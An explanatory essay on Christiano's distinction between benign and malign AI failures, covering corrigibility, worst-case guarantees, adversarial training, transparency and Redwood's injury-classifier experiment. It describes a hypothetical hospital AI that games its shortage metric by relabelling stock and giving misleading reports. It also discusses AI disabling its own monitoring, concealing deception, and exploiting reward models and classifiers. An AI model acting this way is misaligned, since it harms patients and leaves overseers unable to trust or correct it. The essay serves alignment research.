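# Paul Christiano's distinction between benign and malign AI failures

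## What benign and malign failures are

In a *benign failure*, an AI system does not know how to handle a situation and performs poorly. In a *malign failure*, it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (roughly, how to build AI systems that try to do what people want), drew the distinction in the blog post *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, published on 1 February 2018. He reposted it on LessWrong and its sister site the Alignment Forum on 28 January 2019, under the username paulfchristiano.

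Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also lists a period as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and a recent seat on OpenAI's board. The 2018 post addresses the problem that a model can do well on average and still fail disastrously on a rare or unfamiliar input.

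### Average case and worst case

Most current AI systems learn from examples. A developer gives the model many inputs, scores its responses and adjusts it to improve the scores. The *training distribution* is the range of those inputs and how often each occurs. *Average-case performance* is how well the model does on typical inputs, which is roughly what training improves and testing measures. *Worst-case performance* is how badly the model can do on any input. If L(x) is the loss, or badness, of the model's response to an input x, training pushes down the average of L(x), weighted by how often each x occurs in the training distribution. The worst case is the maximum of L(x) over every possible x, including those that the training distribution leaves out.

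A low average does little to limit that maximum. Inputs outside the training distribution don't count toward the average, so the model could do almost anything on them, and rare inputs inside the distribution barely count. Suppose a model responds disastrously to one input in ten million. A test on 100,000 inputs has about a 1 percent chance of finding at least one such case, while a billion uses will produce about a hundred. For most software this is tolerable because somebody notices the fault and fixes it. Christiano had in mind powerful systems that "may be able to quickly cause irreversible damage", so people might not get a chance to correct the fault after the first bad case.

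In Christiano's account, an *overseer* decides which responses count as disastrous. The overseer is a person, or a person with AI assistance, who judges the model's behaviour during training. Christiano's aim was a model that never produces an output the overseer "would diagnose as catastrophically bad". This is much weaker than requiring that the model never make mistakes, and it leaves open which mistakes are forbidden.

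### Two definitions and three tests

In a benign failure, as Christiano defines it, the system meets a novel situation, does not know how to handle it, and so performs poorly. The resulting behaviour may be merely erratic, or it may serve an outside attacker who has found the weak spot. In a malign failure, the system continues to behave competently but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. Christiano's definitions and his remarks about the consequences of each kind of failure together yield three tests.

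One difference between benign and malign failures is whether the system remains competent when it fails. In a benign failure, the ability it showed in training is lost or useless, and its outputs no longer form a plan. In a malign failure, the system keeps all of that ability, and Christiano describes the result as "leveraging the intelligence of the model to do something actively bad". An outsider can partly apply this test by asking how likely anyone would be to produce the bad behaviour by accident.

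Another test is whether the result works systematically against human values. Benign failures do damage, but not consistently in any one direction. Christiano compared them to weaknesses in physical security or software, which create an opening for destructive conflict without determining whom it favours. Malign failures favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, at the expense of what people care about. The test is harder to apply when an attacker exploits the failure. If a thief fools a stock-counting camera with a doctored label, he gets what he wanted and the owner's loss is not random. The camera's failure is still benign, because the plan to steal came from the thief, not from the camera's error.

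The remaining test is whether the failure is dangerous with no other hazard present. An AI system that produces nonsense threatens humanity only if somebody has connected it to something like a missile-warning network, where an incompetent officer would be a threat too. Christiano considers malign failures an existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) even without such a hazard, presumably because a capable enough system with the wrong goal can seek out dangerous means for itself. This can only hold for very capable systems, since a weak program with the wrong goal is just a nuisance.

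The tests mostly agree with one another. They do not have to, and Christiano admitted that the distinction is "not always crisp".

A system that competently pursues the wrong thing can fail malignly even if it hates no one and has no inner life. A benign failure can still cause harm. The medical use of these words is a better guide than the everyday one. A benign tumour can kill a patient if it presses on the wrong part of the brain, but doctors still call it benign because it does not invade and spread.

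### A shortage at a hospital

Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of its drug supplies. The developer trained the system on ten years of purchasing records and scored it only on the number of days a ward ran out of a drug. Then the only factory that makes a common anaesthetic burns down, an event unlike anything in those records.

The system might respond incompetently. In the records, falling deliveries nearly always went with falling demand, so it cuts the standing order for the anaesthetic. Two days later, when the shelves are almost bare, it orders forty times the usual amount from a supplier that has none, then repeats the order. It also buys a large quantity of a children's dose that no ward wants. The pharmacists notice within the week because the orders make no sense. By then surgeons may have cancelled operations and patients may have come to harm. But the orders serve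 no goal, and a pharmacist with a telephone and the authority to override them can fix most of the problem.

Or the system might solve the wrong problem extremely well. It marks the anaesthetic as "discontinued" in the catalogue, so that an empty shelf no longer counts as a shortage. It has porters move the last vials from ward to ward just before each stock count. When a pharmacist asks about deliveries, it gives accurate totals, but for last quarter. Its performance figure stays excellent until an anaesthetist needs the drug and finds none. To do all this, the system needs a good working model of how the hospital counts its stock, who checks the numbers and when.

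The first of these failures is benign and the second malign, because in the second the system used its ability to protect the figure, and it would do so again over a product recall or a theft, harming patients each time. The same fire set off both failures, and the erratic orders could easily hurt more patients in the first week, so neither the trigger nor the amount of harm separates them. The test about other hazards is harder to apply here, because the shortage is a hazard in both cases. Still, a hospital that knows about a shortage can postpone surgery, borrow stock or switch drugs, and the concealment took those options away. A second check on the stock would help a great deal against the erratic system but might help much less against the concealing one, which could plan around it.

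Christiano (2026) raised a similar worry in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warning that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to "cover up their tracks in pursuit of misaligned goals correlated with reward". Keeping the hospital's shortage figure low is a goal of that sort, which stopped going along with good service after ten years.

### From benign agents to benign failures

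Christiano used "benign" to describe agents before he applied it to failures. In March 2017 he proposed a scheme for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The scheme starts with a human expert, H, and assumes that H is benign. Developers use H's judgements to train an agent, A, which is less able than H but much faster. H then gets, say, an hour to make each decision and can consult A thousands of times in that hour. Christiano calls this step *amplification*. The hope is that H decides better with many copies of A than alone, and can therefore oversee the training of a stronger agent. The cycle then repeats.

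The argument for trusting the agents this process produces is inductive. If the overseer is benign and the training is robust, the new agent is benign. If the agent is benign and amplification works as intended, the amplified overseer is also benign, and so on. Christiano wrote that outside the training distribution the agent would remain benign but might be incompetent. This is an early form of the later distinction, since robust training had to preserve the agent's good intent in strange situations but not its skill. He put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at perhaps as high as 50 percent, and thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether training could be robust enough to prevent malign behaviour in general.

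An induction of this kind needs a property that an agent either has or lacks. One difficulty, which Christiano acknowledged, is that an agent may be benign only with some probability. If A goes wrong once in 10,000 answers and H consults it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one bad answer is close to 10 percent, and the next round compounds it. An arguably worse difficulty is that "benign" comes in degrees. In *Corrigibility*, an essay of 10 June 2017, Christiano defined a benign agent as one that "optimizes in accordance with our preferences". If an agent's picture of those preferences is 98 percent right and it optimises hard, the 2 percent it has wrong may matter more than everything else.

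Christiano's answer in that essay was that he "should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity". An agent is *corrigible*, in his broad sense, if it helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences still has reason to improve that idea, because even a rough idea would include the overseer's wish for it to improve. Christiano therefore describes a basin of attraction, in which agents with many different small errors drift towards the same acceptable outcome. He also compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

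The basin of corrigibility makes a sharp line between benign and malign failures conceivable. When the target is corrigibility, an error is benign if it leaves the agent open to correction and malign if it is large enough to push the agent out of the basin. There is no such obvious cutoff when the target is an exact copy of human values, because every error in the copy is a little bit malign. Christiano wrote that the basin "allows us to consider failures as discrete events rather than worrying about slight perturbations". In the 2018 post, he therefore hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour, and called that hope "highly speculative".

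The corrigible agent Christiano has in mind follows the overseer's short-term preferences, one of which is that it should accept correction. It switches off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer prefers at that moment. Another agent might accept correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals and, for now, sees correction as a good way to reach them. If their goals diverge even slightly, that agent and the overseer become opponents, and the agent stops being corrigible just when correction is needed.

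Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher whom Christiano credits with bringing the concept of corrigibility to AI, doubted that it would hold up. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system might look corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme or unforeseen ways once it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons rather than being an explicit rule for it to re-examine. He also thought that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the deception, so a more intelligent agent should get better at predicting what its overseer would object to. These replies offer hope but don't settle the question, and he conceded that learned corrigibility is "vulnerable to failures of robustness/reliability" like anything else a model learns. The property that is supposed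 to clarify the distinction between benign and malign failures could therefore itself fail on an unfamiliar input. *Prize for probable problems* acknowledges that corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, or unable to survive amplification, and that guaranteeing it in the worst case may be impossible.

### How the distinction differs from alignment

Two months after the post on worst-case performance, Christiano published a definition of alignment that is easy to confuse with the absence of malign failures. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (7 April 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. If A believes that H likes apples and buys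 some, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned, although it is mistaken about what H wants.

The two ideas partly coincide. Buying the apples is a benign failure because A lacked a fact but was still trying to please H. A malign failure means that, at least on this occasion, the system was not trying to do what its operator wanted. Neither idea applies well to very simple systems. Christiano remarks that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it cannot recognise H. Similarly, a program that only reads handwritten digits has no other abilities it could use to pursue a wrong goal.

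But alignment classifies systems, while the benign–malign distinction classifies failures, so a misaligned system can fail benignly. The hospital system that hides shortages might also misread a barcode and order the wrong gloves, which would be an honest mistake. Worst-case performance concerns the reverse case, a malign failure in a system that seems aligned. Such a system might try to do what its operators want in all but one situation in ten million, and in that one use its full ability to pursue something else. Most people who had worked with it would call it aligned, and its average-case performance would support that judgment.

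Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned assistant could make includes trying to build an aligned AI and accidentally building an unaligned one. The assistant's failure is benign because it meant well and made a mistake, but the failures of the AI it built may be malign. A benign failure can therefore lead to malign ones, so classifying a single failure as benign or malign does little to predict its consequences.

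Both ideas are also vague because nobody has a settled way to say what an AI system is "trying" to do. The training objective is a poor guide. Christiano points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. Similarly, the hospital's developer cannot infer the system's goal from the figure used to score it. Ten years of low shortage counts are equally consistent with a system that tries to keep patients supplied and one that tries to keep the count low.

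## Why only malign failures would have to be ruled out entirely

Christiano used the distinction to lower the standard that a safe AI system has to meet. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable on every input. He never laid this out as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

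1. Malign failures are an existential risk by themselves.
2. Benign failures do not systematically oppose human values, and people can usually correct them.
3. Nobody can eliminate every benign failure.
4. Never failing malignly is an easy enough property to add to a capable model.

Christiano's proposal to rule out only malign failures entirely is enough as long as people can usually correct benign ones. It also depends on developers being able to build AI systems that never fail malignly, which may be too hard.

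### Why one malign failure may be too many

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that people succeed. If alignment failed as badly as it could, he would expect a loss close to 100 percent. These guesses concern misalignment in general, but they explain why he would not treat a malign failure as an ordinary engineering fault.

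One objection to ruling out every malign failure is that many would be small, and people could retrain the system after catching them. Christiano largely accepts this in his later post *low stakes alignment*. The post describes a setting in which no small group of decisions matters much, because AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they try, developers collect more data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

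So the premise holds only for systems with enough ability, access or numbers to prevent their own repair. Christiano worries that AI will reach that point. He has argued elsewhere that humans would lose control soon after that became possible, because AI systems would have easier ways to take control than winning an open war against a united humanity.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and gets about one of them wrong. Somebody notices the error, undoes the damage and adds the case to the training data. The system could run like this for years. But if an error shuts down the monitoring or locks out the people who do the retraining, they can no longer correct the system. Even if only one error in a thousand does that, the chance of at least one such error in the first year is about 31 percent.

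Even rare failures are therefore tolerable only if the means of correction survives them. Christiano drew much the same distinction. He wrote that when a model does badly on new inputs, developers can retrain it on those inputs and repeat the process. The harder problem is a model that fails by deciding that now is the time to dismantle whatever was supposed to correct it.

A benign failure could also destroy the means of correction through bad luck, but luck is fairly easy to guard against. Suppose there are three independent safeguards, and a random error gets past each of them one time in a hundred. An error will get past all three one time in a million, or about once every 2,700 years if there is one error a day. A system that is trying to get past the safeguards will look for actions that work, so its chance of success can't be calculated by multiplying those probabilities.

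The multiplication also fails if errors are correlated. Thousands of copies of one model might run a country's payments, power and hospitals, all with the same blind spots. Testers who measure one error in a million on ordinary days learn little about what would happen if a banking panic gave every copy the same unfamiliar input. In Christiano's argument, handling that danger is up to whoever decides what to connect the system to and how many backups to keep.

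The *low stakes alignment* post makes the idea of repair more precise. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, assuming the system behaves well afterward. Let k be the number of decisions made before developers can train on the results of a given one. The aim is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total shortfall grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The mathematical argument for such a bound applies only to models whose loss function has a simple bowl shape. Neural networks do not have such a loss function, though Christiano expected them to behave similarly.

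People also have to recognise an error before they can repair it. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there, he wrote, if things got worse in tiny pieces "each of which humans cannot understand". This is a serious gap in the premise that people can usually correct benign failures, because retraining doesn't fix a mistake that every judge has marked as correct.

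### When ignorance creates an opponent

The 2018 post includes an example that is hard to reconcile with the claim that benign failures don't systematically oppose human values. A system makes a slightly wrong prediction of what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits that prediction. The error comes from ignorance, the usual source of benign failures, but the result is an intelligent system working against what the person actually wants.

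Suppose a city council asks such a system for a new freight plan. The system has learned everything the council cares about except quiet at night. If it only chooses among ten plans drawn up by the council's engineers, the gap hardly matters, because none of the ten is unbearable at night. If it searches every possible plan, it may well choose one that sends all the lorries down residential streets at 3 a.m., because night noise doesn't lower a plan's predicted score and empty daytime roads raise it. A more thorough search makes this worse. And if the council is likely to reverse the plan, the highest-scoring plan may be one that is hard to reverse.

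*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* supports this worry mathematically. It analyses the common method of learning a reward model from data and then training a system to score well on it, and finds that a worst-case guarantee is impossible in many reasonable safety settings, perhaps most. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for persistent faults such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety training. The lack of a guarantee does not make disaster likely, and the paper calls its results only weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are too immature for high-stakes use.

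Christiano proposed corrigibility as a way to avoid the hard case. A corrigible freight system would still lack information about the noise, but it would have learned that the council wants to hear about large changes and be able to undo them. It would therefore explain the plan and let the council cancel it, so the mistake would cause the residents only a few bad nights.

However, the system also has to predict the council's wish to stay in control, and a hard enough search could exploit errors in that prediction. Corrigibility helps only if that wish is much easier to predict correctly than everything else the council wants, or if the system does not search for the plan with the highest possible score. Christiano believed the wish was easier to predict, but he had no proof.

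### Attackers and weak helpers

Attackers make benign failures much less random. A thief who finds the one input in a million that fools a payment system can send it repeatedly. Christiano's comparison with security holes allows for this, since thieves, spies and vandals want different things. The comparison is less reassuring if the attacker is another AI system, especially one that the vulnerable system is supposed to supervise.

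FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made that case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful main system rely on helper systems to train it or check it. A helper might, for example, stand in for a human judge and score the main system's answers. If the helper misjudges an unusual answer, its failure is benign, since it just can't judge unusual answers reliably. But training pushes the main system towards anything the helper scores highly, including bad answers that the helper has overrated.

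FAR.AI rated the risk as high when the helper supplies the training signal, and as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples or the helper only audits it. It rated an imitation-based form of amplification in between, because a model that consults copies of itself is well placed to find its own weak spots but has little incentive to exploit them. These ratings are subjective, though FAR.AI had evidence that an attacker trained with relatively little computing power can beat an expert. Its researchers trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in 97 percent of games, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

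One reader replied in an online comment that such failures should be "totally benign" and only lower the system's output. The reply separates three ways in which training on human feedback can fail:

- People reward the wrong thing, perhaps because the system fools them.
- The helper fails to predict what people would reward.
- Training produces a capable system that pursues something other than the reward.

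The commenter saw little danger in a helper that predicts badly. Exploiting such a helper doesn't take much intelligence, so the problem should appear early, and companies that want useful products will pay to fix it.

That seems right for crude exploits. FAR.AI notes that the reward models used to train language models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, and a company would soon notice if its product produced gibberish. The reply is weaker when an exploit also fools people, because customers won't pay to fix a fault they can't see. FAR.AI mentions a training process that learned to make a robot appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

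The two sides disagree less than they seem to. FAR.AI wrote that an aligned main system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous, and it was mainly concerned about the helpers. Developers can tolerate a helper's mistakes if those mistakes only make the main system less useful, but not if the helper is their only means of noticing a malign failure in the main system.

### Why some benign failures will remain

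Some benign failures are unavoidable because the necessary information does not exist. For example, no amount of training on older diseases will settle which drug will cure a virus that appeared last week. A medical model asked this question could decline to answer, but a doctor with a dying patient would count that as a failure too.

Other failures look avoidable but have been very hard to eliminate. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers first described them in image classifiers in 2013. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that one of the best defences available in 2022 could guarantee correct answers on 77.8 percent of test images under a tiny alteration, while the best undefended model scored 91.0 percent on unaltered images. When the permitted alteration was three times as large, and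 still invisible to people, the guaranteed figure fell to 54.6 percent, below the 62 percent that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, scored on ordinary images in 2012.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is evidence that skill alone doesn't make a model hard to exploit. FAR.AI chose Go because the whole point of the game is to withstand an opponent, so a superhuman program should have been unusually resistant to attack. Letting KataGo look further ahead stopped the first attack, but a later one still won 76 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions. More capable models may still outgrow this weakness. Christiano guessed in 2018 that, with enough data and a large enough model, training on altered images would probably make a classifier resist small alterations.

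Nobody in this debate seems to think that all benign failures will go away. Christiano did not expect any model to come close to the right behaviour on every possible input, though perfect play is possible in noughts and crosses. FAR.AI would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick them into handing over 10 percent more in every trade. It gave a 20 percent chance that somebody would find such a solution before AI transforms the world, 45 percent that it would come afterwards and 35 percent that it would never come.

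### A wide margin around catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that much the same flaws would defeat the attempt to exclude malign failures. In a public exchange with Christiano in 2018, he argued that training a model to do X produces something that mostly does X but has odd "squiggles", places where an ordinary-looking input makes it do something else. Adversarial examples expose them in existing models. A powerful AI system would make matters worse by searching hard for effective plans, which are unusual and take it into situations its training never covered. He did not believe that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. Some might only make the system erratic, but others could develop into goals of their own.

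Christiano answered that he wanted a model that never takes actions well designed to break its own training process. Many very different models would meet that condition, so he didn't need to match any behaviour exactly. Similarly, a ship's captain who only has to stay ten miles from the rocks can manage with a much worse chart than one who has to follow a winding channel to the metre. Developers would handle the unusual inputs by continuing to train the system on whatever it actually encountered. That works only if the system survives its early mistakes, which is why the safety margin has to be wide.

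The hope depends on two assumptions, and either could be false. The first is that a model can leave a wide margin without becoming much worse at its job. The second is that training can distinguish a model that always leaves the margin from one that would cross it in some rare case.

Yudkowsky doubted that training could instil the deference Christiano wanted. He accepted that corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, simpler than human values as a whole, but thought that deferring to somebody else conflicts with almost every way a mind might reason. He compared it to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is a prime number. Such a mind may be possible, but its other knowledge would keep pushing it towards the truth (51 is 3 times 17), and examples labelled by people would be a poor way to maintain the false belief. Christiano preferred to ask how much larger a model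 would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job, though neither of them had a measurement.

Another participant in the exchange objected to the idea of a margin. Suppose people want AI to help with something as large as preventing nuclear war. They could split the work into many small decisions and have several copies vote on each, which would deal with random, independent errors but not with a mistaken picture of the world that all the copies share. On this view, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the reasoning in such a task and can't be separated from it and solved as a smaller problem.

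A related comment put the difficulty in a formula. Write π for the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action a when it observes o. Christiano's approach in effect judges the policy by

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)),

where f scores ordinary performance, E takes its average, and c measures how catastrophic the response to an observation is. The subtracted term is the worst case over all observations. But the true value of a policy may look nothing like this. In a computer program, one wrong character can ruin a thousand correct ones, so nobody can score the characters separately and add up the results. Or several copies of a system may need to meet in the same place, where no single choice is good or bad by itself.

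Christiano replied that the catastrophe term was never meant to capture all that, only to stop a few decisions from mattering overwhelmingly more than the rest. He added that being predictable is a separate ability, like being good at chess. His reply answers the programming example better than the nuclear war example, where a few decisions might matter overwhelmingly.

But even there, the objection is stronger against requiring that an AI never fail *catastrophically* than against requiring that it never fail *malignly*. An AI adviser that misreads a rival government and recommends a disastrous treaty has made an honest mistake, as human advisers have done. Christiano's weaker requirement is that the adviser never works competently to deceive its own side or to stop anyone from replacing it. That requirement is easier to separate from the rest of the task, but it doesn't protect people from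 the disastrous treaty.

### Acceptable behaviour

Christiano later wrote about *acceptable* behaviour instead of failures, in "Worst-case guarantees", an updated version of the 2018 post. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked with him at OpenAI, quoted its two conditions for acceptability in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* in 2019: if a model always behaves acceptably and also "achieves a high reward on average, we can be happy", and requiring it always to behave acceptably "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

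The conditions are hard to meet together. "Never harm anyone" would satisfy the condition about being happy, but no useful surgeon or driver could promise it. "Never use the word *poison*" is easy to obey but protects nobody. A workable standard has to lie somewhere between these, and Hubinger suggested that it might include corrigibility or a ban on deception. He considered honest mistakes acceptable, as well as a failure to do anything interesting at all. A medical model that can't find a treatment for the new virus can therefore say so, or even guess wrong, without breaking the rule.

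Christiano described a similar target in *My research methodology*. He called an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it would "strategically deceive me and resist my attempts to correct its behavior". The term covers few kinds of behaviour, but he wanted training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how they would lead to such behaviour, whatever turned out to be true of neural networks.

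Robustness work would then have to guarantee acceptable behaviour on every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Good test results come nowhere near guaranteeing that. Hubinger used a simple model in which each decision has the same unknown chance of being acceptable, with every value of that chance equally likely at the start. If a system has made M decisions in training, all acceptable, the probability of at least one unacceptable decision in the next N is N/(M + N + 1). After a billion acceptable training decisions, a system that makes a million decisions a day would still have a 27 percent chance of making an unacceptable one in its first year. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take about 36 billion acceptable training decisions. The model also assumes that the situations in use are just like those in training, and this assumption would fail for a system that is looking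 for a difference between them.

Robustness work would not need to stop a system from giving wrong answers, declining to answer, or losing money to a clever fraudster, provided that people can see the damage and recover from it. But a helper whose mistakes could hide a malign failure in the system it checks would need either much greater reliability or a different design. So would a system that searches without limit for the plan that best fits its guess about what people want.

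## How the distinction changes the search for failures

Christiano's 2018 post proposed three ways to make a model behave acceptably on every input. In *adversarial training*, testers search for inputs on which the model fails and train it on them. *Verification* means trying to prove that no input causes a given failure. *Transparency*, also called interpretability, means working out what the model computes internally. Christiano found all three very difficult, but each gets easier if it only has to deal with malign failures.

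### Testing and proof

Testers will always miss some failures. To illustrate this, Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so each one takes twice as long to find as the one before. A team that searched a thousand times longer would find only about ten more. Real use covers far more situations than testing does and will expose failures that testers missed.

Looking only for malign failures helps in two ways. First, the model doesn't need new knowledge to pass. The concealing hospital system only has to stop concealing, while the erratic one would have to learn what a factory fire does to drug supplies. Second, testers can catch a malign failure before it happens. If they get the model to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions, they can count that as a failure and train against it. This doesn't work for a mistake that comes from ignorance,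 because it has no such reasoning behind it.

Verification checks a whole range of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one. For an image classifier, a verifier might let every pixel vary slightly and calculate the limits within which the output must stay. If those limits are acceptable, no image in the range causes a failure. The calculation becomes extremely hard for large models. It also requires a formal specification of what to prove, and nobody can write one for "gives the right answer" or "never fails malignly". One of Christiano's suggestions was to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the standard for a faster model.

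Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that most verification methods consult the standard freely, and he expected a worst-case guarantee to need far more consultations than training does. Christiano replied that the overhead could be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that his objection did not always hold. Answering correctly every time is as hard as the task itself, but even a model that produces random noise meets the requirement of never working competently against its overseer.

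### Why the overseer has to be more capable

All three methods need someone who can recognise a malign failure. When the hospital system answers a question about deliveries with accurate totals for the wrong quarter, a busy pharmacist may not notice the mistake. Christiano therefore assumed that the overseer would be significantly more capable than the model being trained. He hoped to get such an overseer through amplification, which uses many copies of the current model. He thought researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

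Amplification could help with each method. It could make the tester more powerful and let developers build a trusted standard for verification one step at a time. It may matter most for transparency, because Christiano thought that deeply understanding a model's reasoning probably takes much more intelligence than the model has.

But if the copies share a malign tendency, the overseer built from them may share it too. Hubinger called this the recursion problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and suggested using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer. If something went wrong, the overseer could search the saved versions for the point where the bad behaviour began, and developers could retrain from just before it. This works only if the model can't learn to deceive its overseer between checks.

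### Why a malign failure should leave traces

Christiano thought transparency much more promising for malign failures than for benign ones, at least in models trained by gradient descent. This method repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. His argument has four steps:

1. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence to do something bad.
2. Training is the only source of that intelligence.
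3. Training improves only the computations that affect the model's behaviour on training inputs. A part that never does anything there can't become intelligent.
4. So the computation behind a malign failure must already do something on training inputs, even if it causes no harm there.

Researchers could therefore study the model on its training data, without having to imagine every possible input. The concealing hospital system, for example, has to predict when staff will count the stock. If it learned to do that in training, researchers should be able to find the prediction in its computation on ordinary days. The erratic system fails because it learned nothing about factory fires, so it has no computation about fires for them to find.

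Shah read this as an assumption that AI systems won't generalise well beyond their training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano replied that a model may behave very intelligently in situations unlike any in training, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something useful in training, because nothing else would have made them intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification and said he had misread a sentence in the post. He also objected that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing that people will see and understand every possible failure, and that objection stands.

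The clarified argument narrows the search, but what researchers find may be ambiguous. Planning is useful for almost any goal, so watching a model plan well on training inputs doesn't show what it would plan for elsewhere. Christiano suggested that a model which fails malignly under certain conditions must, in some sense, be checking for those conditions during training, though the check could be a very small part of its computation. Another commenter imagined a model that spends 99 percent of its thinking on being helpful and 1 percent, well hidden, on looking for a chance to misbehave. Christiano replied that gradient descent keeps only what improves behaviour in training, so the hidden part would have to be connected to the useful parts, which gives researchers a way to look for it. He agreed that the real question was whether their tools would be good enough to notice it.

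*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a harder case, in which a model is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. All the intelligence needed for the deception would be at work in training, as Christiano's argument requires, but the deceptive plan would not exist yet, so researchers would have to predict it from the model's goals and abilities.

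### Describing a situation without constructing it

Some dangerous inputs cannot be produced in testing. For these, Christiano proposed *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the tester only has to describe a dangerous situation. To test how the hospital system would behave in a year-long strike, the tester would describe the strike instead of faking a year of convincing records. The overseer would then judge, partly from the model's internal workings, whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation.

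Christiano set two conditions for relaxed adversarial training. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably under every permitted description, and the tester must be able to easily find any description under which it would not. The first condition rules out descriptions that assume the failure, such as "a situation that makes the model want to harm people", because no model could pass that test. Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and the model would misbehave in half of such cases, it adds 1 in 2,000 to the estimated risk. Far-fetched descriptions then count for little, but testers have to estimate both probabilities well. They can't estimate the chance of misbehavior by running the model on examples, so the method depends heavily on transparency.

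### Redwood Research's injury experiment

The best-known early attempt at very high reliability through ordinary adversarial training was an experiment that Christiano proposed to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury. One language model proposed sentences until a second, much smaller model, the classifier, accepted one that did not seem to involve an injury.

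The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages to fool it, GPT-3 paraphrased those into 12,514 more, and contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. For the final tests, the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury. This threshold excluded about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected story quality.

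The strict threshold accounted for most of the reduction in injuries. Even before adversarial training, the filter cut the share of sentences with injuries from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, and the training made no measurable difference to that figure. In a test on 100,033 ordinary examples, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. Adversarial training did slow deliberate attacks. Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time a contractor needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

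Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage that the classifier accepted even though it described an explicit, violent death. Many of the contractors' examples had been borderline, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones.

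These were mostly benign failures. The classifier missed injuries because it didn't understand what it read, and the researchers later acknowledged that a model doing its best could fail in the same way. A larger model would probably have done better, but the improvement wouldn't have taught anyone much about alignment. The experiment can't show whether adversarial training removes an unintended goal, because nothing suggests that the classifier had one. It does show how hard it is to eliminate failures, even on a simple task with a small model.

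For later work, the team wanted tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. They suggested training the story-writing model itself and counting only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak model would then almost never fail by accident, and a model able to write such a description should also be able to learn to avoid writing one.

### Searching for goals that researchers planted

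Later studies address malign failures more directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit and then test whether others can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams looked for the goal without being told what it was, and three found it.

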